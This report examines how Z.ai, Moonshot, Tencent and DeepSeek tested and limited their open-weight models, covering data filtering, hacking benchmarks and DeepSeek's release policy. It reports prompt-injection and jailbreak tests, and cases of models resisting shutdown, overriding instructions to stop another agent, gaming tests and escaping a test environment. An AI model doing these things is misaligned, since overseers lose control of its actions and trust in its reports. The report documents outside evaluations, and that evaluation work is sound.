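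GLM-5.2 did better at resisting malicious instructions, a safeguard that matters to ordinary users. CAISI hid these instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents that the model handled as an agent. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. Attacks that CAISI developed for each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American models.

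Since CAISI added no filters, the refusals in unmodified copies must come from how Z.ai trained the model. CAISI did not test copies with their refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Z.ai released its next flagship, GLM-5.3, more cautiously. It launched the model on its own services on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted to test and strengthen its controls first because it considered the model very capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

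In the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, and its score on CyberGym, which tests this skill, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, the surprise was how much better the model became at turning flaws into attacks. Its score on ExploitBench, which measures this ability, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

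GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. Two weeks was enough time to adjust that training or add filters to the service, but not to repeat pretraining with filtered data.

The delay is still a documented case of staged deployment, which no developer in Casper and colleagues' survey had reported. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

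The hold also seems to have covered only the larger model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter version, when the full model's weights were still due. Anthropic later tested Flash with public information about two known flaws, one in the Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Flash combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

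### What the warnings protected

Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights. These warnings protect other people's software but don't change the model. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can still use it to look for the same flaws, but will find fewer if the organisations have patched their systems.

Z.ai published a ledger of the software flaws its models had found. SemiAnalysis counts 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, the oldest dating from 1981. It classes 1,097 as medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes over 1,000 as high or critical. These are Z.ai's own figures. According to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai had disclosed the details of only 53 flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo.

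An embargo is normal practice, because publishing a flaw before a fix exists would help attackers. But if developers had started only at launch, they would have had to fix about 170 flaws a day to finish in the two weeks before the weights came out. Users would then have had to install the fixes. Z.ai may have warned some projects earlier, and it offered to have GLM scan the code of open-source projects for further bugs. The warnings also don't cover flaws in software written later.

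Z.ai publicly argues for releasing model weights on the grounds that defenders need open tools too. In a post that Axios quotes, the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield." Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers such arguments overstated. He told TechCrunch, as The Next Web reports, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His objection is strongest for organisations that are slow to install updates, because they would gain little from a two-week warning.

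### Whether the review changed the model

Z.ai said at launch that it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These safeguards could be in the weights or only on Z.ai's servers. The model card gives detailed cyber scores but no refusal rates, so readers can't use it to compare the model before and after the review.

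The released weights show little sign of strong new safeguards. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic keeps out of general release because of its cyber skills.

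Anthropic also made an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that the copy's refusals weakened, but it could still do most normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the same edit has worked on many other open models, so it would be surprising if it failed on GLM-5.3.

### Cheating on tests

Z.ai has disclosed more about another alignment problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used a separate AI agent to grade GLM-5.3's work during training. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a known correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. This makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by submitting work that only looks complete.

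In some of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory after the testers told it not to, and reached correct answers that way. Help Net Security reports that the testers interpreted this as reward hacking and warned companies to check whether the model follows restrictions before giving it more autonomy. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, but its other tests didn't forbid this.

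This work makes commercial sense because a business that pays for a coding agent will notice if the agent fakes its results. But it may never learn that a criminal used another copy of the same model.

### Did the pledge matter?

The Seoul pledge is a poor predictor of what its signatories do. OpenAI signed it and tested gpt-oss by retraining it to be harmful before releasing the weights. Z.ai made the same promises, but there is no public record of a similar test on GLM. Mistral also signed and has published little safety evidence.

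Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June without reporting cyber results, but two months later it delayed GLM-5.3 after seeing how good the model had become at hacking. This timing suggests that the model's hacking ability was a more immediate reason for the review than the pledge. The pledge's provisions on testing for severe threats and planning ahead may still have made Z.ai readier to respond. But Z.ai did not say in advance what level of capability would trigger a delay, so outsiders can't tell whether it was following a rule.

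The decision is also consistent with commercial motives. The delay lasted only two weeks and gave security companies early access to a model that Z.ai was promoting as a tool for defenders. Legal pressure is a weaker explanation. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. China's draft export ban came after the weights were public.

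Z.ai did not respond to TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2. It also had no immediate comment on Irregular's findings about GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

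## Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro: open weights with cyber data removed

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, removed cyber material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the model's weights in November 2026. *Deep Ignorance* had tested filtering on 6.9-billion-parameter models built for research. Moonshot applied a similar idea to a 2.8-trillion-parameter commercial model, about 400 times as large, and reported its scores with and without the filtering.

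The filtering had a small effect. K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether retraining restores the ability that filtering removed.

### What Moonshot removed and kept

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3, the company's July model, with far more computing power spent on the later stages of training.

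The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot noticed during development that cyber content and exercises in finding software flaws had ended up in its mid-training text and reinforcement-learning environments. Mid-training continues a model's training on selected material after pretraining, and the environments are simulated tasks on which the model practises. Moonshot removed the cyber material from both and kept the general programming material.

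K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so it probably keeps whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from the beginning without most of the hazardous text, so Moonshot's version of the technique is weaker. It is also much easier to use, because a company that discovers a problem late can change the stages after pretraining without redoing it.

Press reports don't say how much data Moonshot removed or how it identified that data, and another developer would need to know both to copy the filter. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report, but calls its account of the cyber measures frank and unusual.

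The filtered model is still strong at programming. Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Filtering may have reduced its programming ability, but it is impossible to tell by how much without a coding score for the unfiltered version.

### How much hacking ability the filtering removed

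Moonshot measured the effect on xdev-bench-hard, an internal test in which a model finds and exploits software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a story that The Indian Express also carried. The drop is 9.5 percentage points. As a share of the unfiltered score, it is

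$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5} \approx 0.105$$

or about a tenth. OpenAI had only been able to compare gpt-oss with a different model, o4-mini, so Moonshot's comparison is a more direct test of what filtering did.

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that the model's predecessor, K3, scored 33 on the same test. The score therefore rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by about 57 without it, so filtering prevented roughly a sixth of the improvement.

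Colville writes that Moonshot attributed the remaining gain to better coding data in general. He concludes that filtering slows the growth of cyber ability but doesn't stop it as long as general coding ability keeps improving. His conclusion fits the overlap between programming and hacking, which Casper and colleagues had listed as an open problem.

The measured effect may also be less certain than the decimal places suggest, because the test may have only 21 problems. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives scores on the same test of 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and 57.1% for GLM-5.3. Those two scores and the three for Moonshot's models all match a whole number of problems out of 21, with 17 for K3.1 Pro, 19 for the unfiltered version and 7 for K3. If the test does have 21 problems, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer than the unfiltered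 version.

A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On those numbers, the filtered and unfiltered versions failed six times in total. If those failures were split at random between the two versions, the filtered one would have at least four of them about a third of the time. A larger test might show that filtering had a bigger effect than Moonshot measured, or almost no effect.

The site also lists results on two other cyber benchmarks, as percentages:

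| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | Not given | Not given | 85.7 |

K3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.3 on all three tests, even though Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws and Moonshot had removed such exercises from K3.1 Pro's training data. So an open model's hacking ability depends on more than whether its developer trained it to hack.

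### Staying behind the frontier

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the scores above, it met that aim. But GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no version of Kimi, filtered or unfiltered, could have scored higher. It is unclear whether Moonshot needed the filter to stay behind the frontier.

Colville reports a much narrower gap on a benchmark he describes as key, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 beat K3.1 Pro by only 3 percentage points. The wider gaps in the table show that this small lead doesn't mean the two models are nearly equal at hacking overall.

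Moonshot's standard is also looser than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss. OpenAI compared its model with existing open ones, while Moonshot's comparison includes closed models, which criminals can't use freely. An open model slightly weaker than the best closed one could therefore help an attacker a great deal. The standard becomes easier to meet whenever a company releases a more capable closed model.

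K3.1 Pro may well have given the public access to more hacking ability than other open models do. According to Colville, it scored highest among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's own cyber benchmarks. DeepSeek's model did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal test, so the ranking depends on the benchmark.

Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that get little attention. That is a real benefit, but filtering out cyber data probably makes K3.1 Pro slightly less useful to defenders too.

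### What happens in downloaded copies

Moonshot launched the model on its own services on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Colville dates the release to 5 November, the day TechNode reported it in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The time difference with Beijing probably explains the discrepancy.

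The licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Metro Libre describes two conditions, both commercial. Companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the largest products must display the model's name.

Because Moonshot changed the training, unmodified copies have the same reduced cyber ability. Keeping that ability reduced is harder if someone tampers with the weights. Reuters notes that nobody has independently verified Moonshot's results, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison with the unfiltered version because Moonshot does not appear to have published it.

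Outsiders could, however, train the public weights on hacking tasks to test whether the lost ability comes back and the score rises towards 90.5%. OpenAI's researchers did this kind of training on gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Neither Moonshot nor anyone else appears to have published an equivalent for K3.1 Pro.

The lost cyber ability may be easier to restore than the biology knowledge missing from the models in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro already programs well and probably retains much of K3's security knowledge. An attacker could also build new training tasks from publicly known software flaws and automatically check whether each attack worked, whereas good training data for biology is harder to get.

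The model's size is a bigger obstacle. IT之家 calculates that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, or about 1.4 terabytes compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Both are far too large for a home computer, and retraining takes more memory than running the model. Most hobbyists therefore can't retrain it, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could. They might not bother, because the released model already solves about four in five of the problems on Moonshot's test.

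Outside testers have so far looked mainly at capability and refusals. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of Artificial Analysis' cyber questions on safety grounds. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it almost always refuses openly harmful requests, but users can easily get past those refusals. Data filtering is meant to limit the harm when they do, but K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability.

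### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat, also reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Ding and Anderson do not say whether Tencent filtered data, trained the model to refuse or did something else, and they give no scores. Hy4 is therefore evidence that the concern has spread among Chinese developers, but it is little help in judging which technique works.

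Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, explained the concern at an event in Hong Kong that month. He said models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. Alibaba used cyber filtering and also kept Qwen4-Max's weights private, which is a stronger restriction.

Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, though no current method can eliminate a model's risk. Moonshot's model remained competitive at programming, which supports his claim about cost, but the company's results are much weaker evidence of effectiveness.

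### Law, research and reputation

In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on exporting AI technology for cyberattacks. Reuters reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. The draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Ding and Anderson add that language models the government considers "world-leading" could face restrictions on overseas deployment.

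Such rules would give Moonshot a reason to reduce its model's hacking ability and to describe the model as behind the frontier. But the draft came out only about a week before the launch, and Moonshot must have filtered the data before it finished training. The draft could have influenced how Moonshot presented the model, but it is a poor explanation for the filtering unless the company knew about the plans in advance.

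The proposal was also still open for public comment when Moonshot launched the model, and it is unclear whether posting weights for worldwide download would count as an export. The proposal may be meant to do more than prevent misuse. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. Later models may face more legal pressure, because China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

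Published research could have influenced Moonshot earlier. *Deep Ignorance* had been public for more than a year, and Colville notes that Z.ai and Concordia AI had proposed data filtering in their September framework. Neither he nor Reuters reports that Moonshot credited any particular paper. The release counts as adoption because Moonshot documented the filtering, but Moonshot may not have taken the idea from the research, since developers were already filtering harmful data before *Deep Ignorance* appeared.

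Moonshot also had reason to repair its reputation. Outside researchers had bypassed the safety rules of earlier Kimi models, Mint reports, and K3 had broken out of a UK AI Security Institute test environment, according to Ding and Anderson. Removing cyber data does not stop jailbreaks, but it gives the company a safety measure it can cite.

K3's hacking ability had caused less alarm than its behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested that ability in July and reported the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). By the time K3.1 Pro launched, concern about hacking had grown. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026)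 describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that month that people were calling "Black October". The disclosures came too late to affect the training, but they made a model with reduced hacking skills easier to defend in public.

Moonshot's immediate reason for filtering its data was probably what it found in its training material. It could remove the cyber exercises with little effort and without losing the programming skills that customers pay for. This makes late filtering far more attractive to a developer than TAR, although Moonshot has not yet shown that the filtering withstands an attacker.

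## DeepSeek: from undocumented testing to conditions on release

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou-based AI developer, published little safety evidence when it released its R1 model in January 2025. In December 2026 it adopted rules under which it may refuse to publish a model's weights. Z.ai had already delayed the weights of one model and Alibaba had withheld others, but neither had announced in advance what would lead it to do so. DeepSeek does not appear to have applied its rules to a release decision yet, so people can judge the rules only by their content and DeepSeek's record.

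### From R1 to V3.2

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the open reasoning models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as competing with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers and also checked the written reasoning for harm. Unmodified copies of R1 keep whatever protection this training gives.

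DeepSeek reported no tests of dangerous capabilities when it released R1. Casper and colleagues' survey also found no mention of data curation, tampering tests or any of the other classes of safeguard it covered. DeepSeek had signed China's domestic AI safety commitments only a month earlier, so its promises about red-teaming and transparency had little visible effect on R1.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper that included a safety evaluation. According to *Nature*'s news coverage, DeepSeek added details about safety in response to reviewers' comments. *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an unofficial online summary, lists six public safety benchmarks and DeepSeek's own test set, which covers 28 categories of risk. R1 did about as well as leading models on the public benchmarks and was weakest on intellectual property.

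DeepSeek also described its risk controls, which combine a keyword filter with a model that reviews content for risk, but a downloaded copy of R1 doesn't include them. Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models* reports that DeepSeek found R1 and V3, an earlier model, could be jailbroken and remained vulnerable without external safety measures. This warning is useful to a company deciding whether to add its own filter, but it came almost eight months after people began downloading R1.

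Peer review seems to have added more to R1's public safety record than the voluntary commitments did, but it did not set a lasting pattern. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and appears to have reported no pre-release safety tests, though it may have run some privately.

### V4 and the outside testers

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. It released the official V4 Pro on 13 August under the permissive MIT licence, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026). The hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, describes V4 Pro as "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available".

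Outside testers judged V4 less favorably. CAISI, using a set of tests it had fixed in advance, found that V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek's technical report had left out, including one on hacking. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4 Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle against attempts to get harmful help from it.

DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September and released an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. The company's claims about the update, as reported in Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, concern coding, work as an agent, speed and price. It is unclear how much safety testing DeepSeek did before releasing either model. The most detailed evidence comes from two Chinese organisations, Fangcun AI and Concordia AI, which tested whether a DeepSeek model would let someone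 switch it off.

### Fangcun: a warning and an instruction

Fangcun AI is a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash-1017 as an agent to see whether the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or private access. Testing began before the model's release, so Fangcun presumably started with the earlier V4 systems it used for comparison.

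In the shutdown tests, the model received a warning that software was about to shut it down. It disabled that software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun also told the model to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Blanco (2026), in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, puts the second figure between 2% and 2.56%.

An agent that receives only a warning can't tell whether its user would rather have the job finished or the machine stopped. The large drop suggests that much of the 39% came from this ambiguity rather than a fixed tendency to resist shutdown. The ambiguity is still a problem for users, who may not think to add the instruction. Even at a 2% failure rate, an operator who tried to stop agents 10,000 times would fail about 200 times.

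Another of Fangcun's tests shows that clear instructions do not always work. During a long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free memory, despite being told not to interfere with it. The model also exploited gaps in monitoring and followed deceptive instructions in long tasks. It did better than earlier V4 systems in tests of blackmail, in tests of access to dangerous tools, and when explicitly told to allow shutdown.

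### Concordia: with and without provider filters

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, the safety organisation that wrote a framework for open-weight developers with Z.ai, to test V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings and that the two agreed the payment in advance, regardless of the results. Concordia also has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. Concordia therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting DeepSeek, but it published several unflattering results.

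The team tested the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the April preview, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covered five areas:

- **Cyberattacks.** The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology.** It beat human baselines on some tests and could make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences.
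- **Chemistry.** It knew a lot, but did not match the strongest of the other models on difficult reasoning or hazardous compounds.
- **Manipulation.** Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics more often than before, though still less often than the other models.
- **Loss of control.** It had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods.

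In the shutdown tests, V4 Pro rewrote the script meant to stop it in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1-Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| Funding from DeepSeek | None | Paid for the assessment |
| What the testers changed | The instruction to the model | The protections around the model |
| Interfered with shutdown | 39% after a bare warning | 40% without guardrails |
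| Interfered after the change | 2% when told to allow shutdown | 12% with guardrails |

The 39% and 40% figures are probably similar by coincidence. The organisations tested different models, and Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service, which may have had protections switched on. The table also does not show that an instruction works better than a filter, because nobody has published a test of both on the same model.

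Both organisations found that their model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Concordia saw this frequently in its shutdown benchmark and advises interpreting the results cautiously. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might treat the script as part of a puzzle and interfere with it more often than it would in real work.

### What the tests mean for people who run the weights

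For a downloaded copy of V4 Pro, Concordia's 40% figure is a better guide than its 12% figure, because the provider's guardrails stay on the provider's servers. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) raises the same concern for companies that prefer to host their own models.

However, anyone running a copy can add Fangcun's instruction to the system message. This is free and might prevent many of the failures, although Fangcun tested it on a different DeepSeek model. A more dependable precaution is to keep the shutdown control on a separate machine or account that the agent has no permission to change.

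Safety depends even more on the service when users attempt jailbreaks. When Concordia adapted its attacks to the model, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. A hospital that downloads V4 Pro and adds no filter therefore gets a much less protected system than someone who uses the API with guardrails.

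Neither organisation retrained the model or edited its weights, so their results apply only to copies that people leave alone.

Concordia published its assessment in late November, about 15 weeks after the August weights became available for download. The assessment could inform users and influence later models, but it came too late to affect that release. Under the policy DeepSeek announced about a week later, this kind of testing takes place before a release.

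### The December 2026 policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy on 3 December. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will approve online service and open weights separately. DeepSeek can therefore judge a model safe enough for its website but not for download.

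*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) is the most detailed press account. DeepSeek will examine what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in each channel reduce the risk enough. It will then give the model a level for each kind of risk by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and a set of frontier models that includes leading closed ones.

| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
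|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, protections, tests without external guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a recorded safety margin, and committee approval |

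A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after protections. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area. This makes sense because a model with mediocre overall scores can still be unusually good at hacking.

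At L2, DeepSeek must prioritise protections that still work after release. That condition would favour filtering training data over running a filter on DeepSeek's servers, and it gives the company a reason to look at research on durable safeguards. The press accounts describe general measures, including checking and cleaning the pretraining data and using labelled examples in later training, but do not name a particular technique.

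DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee to oversee and carry out the policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may also invite outside experts. The staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

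In each new model card, DeepSeek must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy. The card must also list the risks covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give reasons for the release. DeepSeek published nothing like this with R1. If it follows the rule, outsiders will be able to tell which risks it tested for and which it left out.

### A model at L3 in one area

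Suppose a new DeepSeek model trails the best open-weight models in three areas: biology and chemistry, manipulation, and loss of control. On a cyber test, it scores 87, while the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 85. The new model is therefore L1 in the first three areas and L3 in cyberattacks.

1. DeepSeek assesses the model for its website and API with the filters running. If they reduce the cyber risk enough, it can launch the online service.
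2. It makes a separate decision about the weights. The three L1 ratings do not offset the L3 rating, because reaching the frontier in one area is enough to trigger the strictest rule.
3. It tests the model without the service's filters and estimates how much harm people could do with a downloaded copy. It compares the result with its red line for cyberattacks.
4. If there is a clear margin, DeepSeek records it internally. The committee can then approve the release, and the model card must give the reasons.
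5. If there is no margin, DeepSeek keeps the weights private.

凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists DeepSeek's other options when the remaining risk is unacceptable: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous capability. If removing the capability lowered the cyber score to 55, the model would be L1. At 70, it would be L2 and would still need the red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

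Moonshot's experience suggests this last route is hard. Its filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test by only about a tenth. A similar reduction would take the hypothetical model from 87 to about 78, still well above the best open model's score.

### Levels that move with competitors

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a model's rating can fall even though its weights stay the same. If DeepSeek kept the hypothetical model private and a competitor then published one that scored 90, DeepSeek's model would drop from L3 to L1 in cyberattacks, though an attacker could do as much harm with it as before. At the current lag between open and closed models, that drop could come in less than a year.

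OpenAI made the same added-risk argument for gpt-oss. Its weakness is that the least careful developer can set the baseline for everyone else. But OpenAI also had an absolute limit, its High threshold. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as one too, but its policy requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. If a competitor published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could rate its own slightly weaker model L1 and skip that analysis.

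The policy could limit this problem because, 程 reports, DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a release's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk. Many small increases would then show up in the records, although it is unclear whether they could block an L1 release.

Another weakness is that the levels mainly compare what models can do, although DeepSeek also plans to test how they tend to behave. Concordia found V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested, so it would probably be rated L1 throughout. Yet it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of cases and lost much of its safety under jailbreaks. For loss of control especially, a model's tendency to resist shutdown may matter as much as its capabilities.

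The tests without filters might catch such problems, but accounts differ on when DeepSeek must run them. ChinaTechNews and TechNode say they are required for any open-weight release, whereas 程 and IT之家 list them as a condition at L2. If 程 and IT之家 are right, DeepSeek could publish an L1 model without running them.

V4.1-Flash-1017 might have faced stricter rules than V4 Pro. It beat GLM-5.3 and the later Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal hacking test, which suggests it was at least L2 in cyberattacks. But Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro first among open models on its own cyber tests, so a model's level can depend on which tests DeepSeek chooses.

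DeepSeek has conflicting incentives in that choice. V4 Pro is easier to market if it looks close to the best closed models, but easier to release under the policy if it looks slightly behind them. Choosing the tests before seeing any results, as CAISI does, would be a good safeguard against this.

Closed models are also hard to compare against. They refuse many hacking tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did in the comparison with Mistral's Large 4, so their scores can understate their abilities. If DeepSeek counted refusals as failures, it would underestimate the frontier and rate too many of its own models L3, though this would at least make the company more cautious.

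### Private margins and public weights

Outsiders will find an L3 decision hard to check. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. DeepSeek will give its reasons in the model card, but readers may not learn how close the model came to a red line. Some judgement is unavoidable, since no single score can show how much a model would help someone plan an attack, but Meta still publishes example thresholds.

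The committee does not fully solve this problem because its members come from teams with a stake in the product, and outside experts join only if DeepSeek invites them. Commissioned assessments like Concordia's would be a stronger check if DeepSeek arranged them before releasing the weights and let the testers publish whatever they found.

The tests without filters are an improvement because they show how a model behaves when a downloader runs it unchanged. But no account of the policy mentions a malicious fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If DeepSeek tests only the unmodified weights, the actual safety margin will be smaller than the measured one.

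After releasing a model, DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports about it and accept complaints. Long before this policy, in February 2025, the security company Check Point reported that criminals were using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to develop malicious software. Reports like this can help DeepSeek train and filter its next model, but not the ones it has already released.

The policy also relies on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of risk. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for most of its weights, doesn't restrict what people use a model for. To impose such terms, DeepSeek would have to add them separately or change the licence, and neither would deter someone already planning a crime.

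Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not named any model it will withhold. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company plans to review its rules at least once a year, so they could soon change.

### Where the policy came from

The policy's clearest link to earlier safety work is through Concordia. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework's first version, from July 2025, used red lines for risks that developers should not tolerate and yellow lines for early warnings. DeepSeek has kept the red lines, but its levels depend on how a model compares with competing models.

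Concordia had several chances to influence DeepSeek. It published its open-weight framework with Z.ai in September, assessed V4 Pro for DeepSeek in November and has the cooperation agreement. The reference to Framework 2.0 is direct evidence that DeepSeek used published safety work. Because the framework is a method for managing risk rather than a technique for changing a model, it counts as adoption in a released model only once DeepSeek applies it to one.

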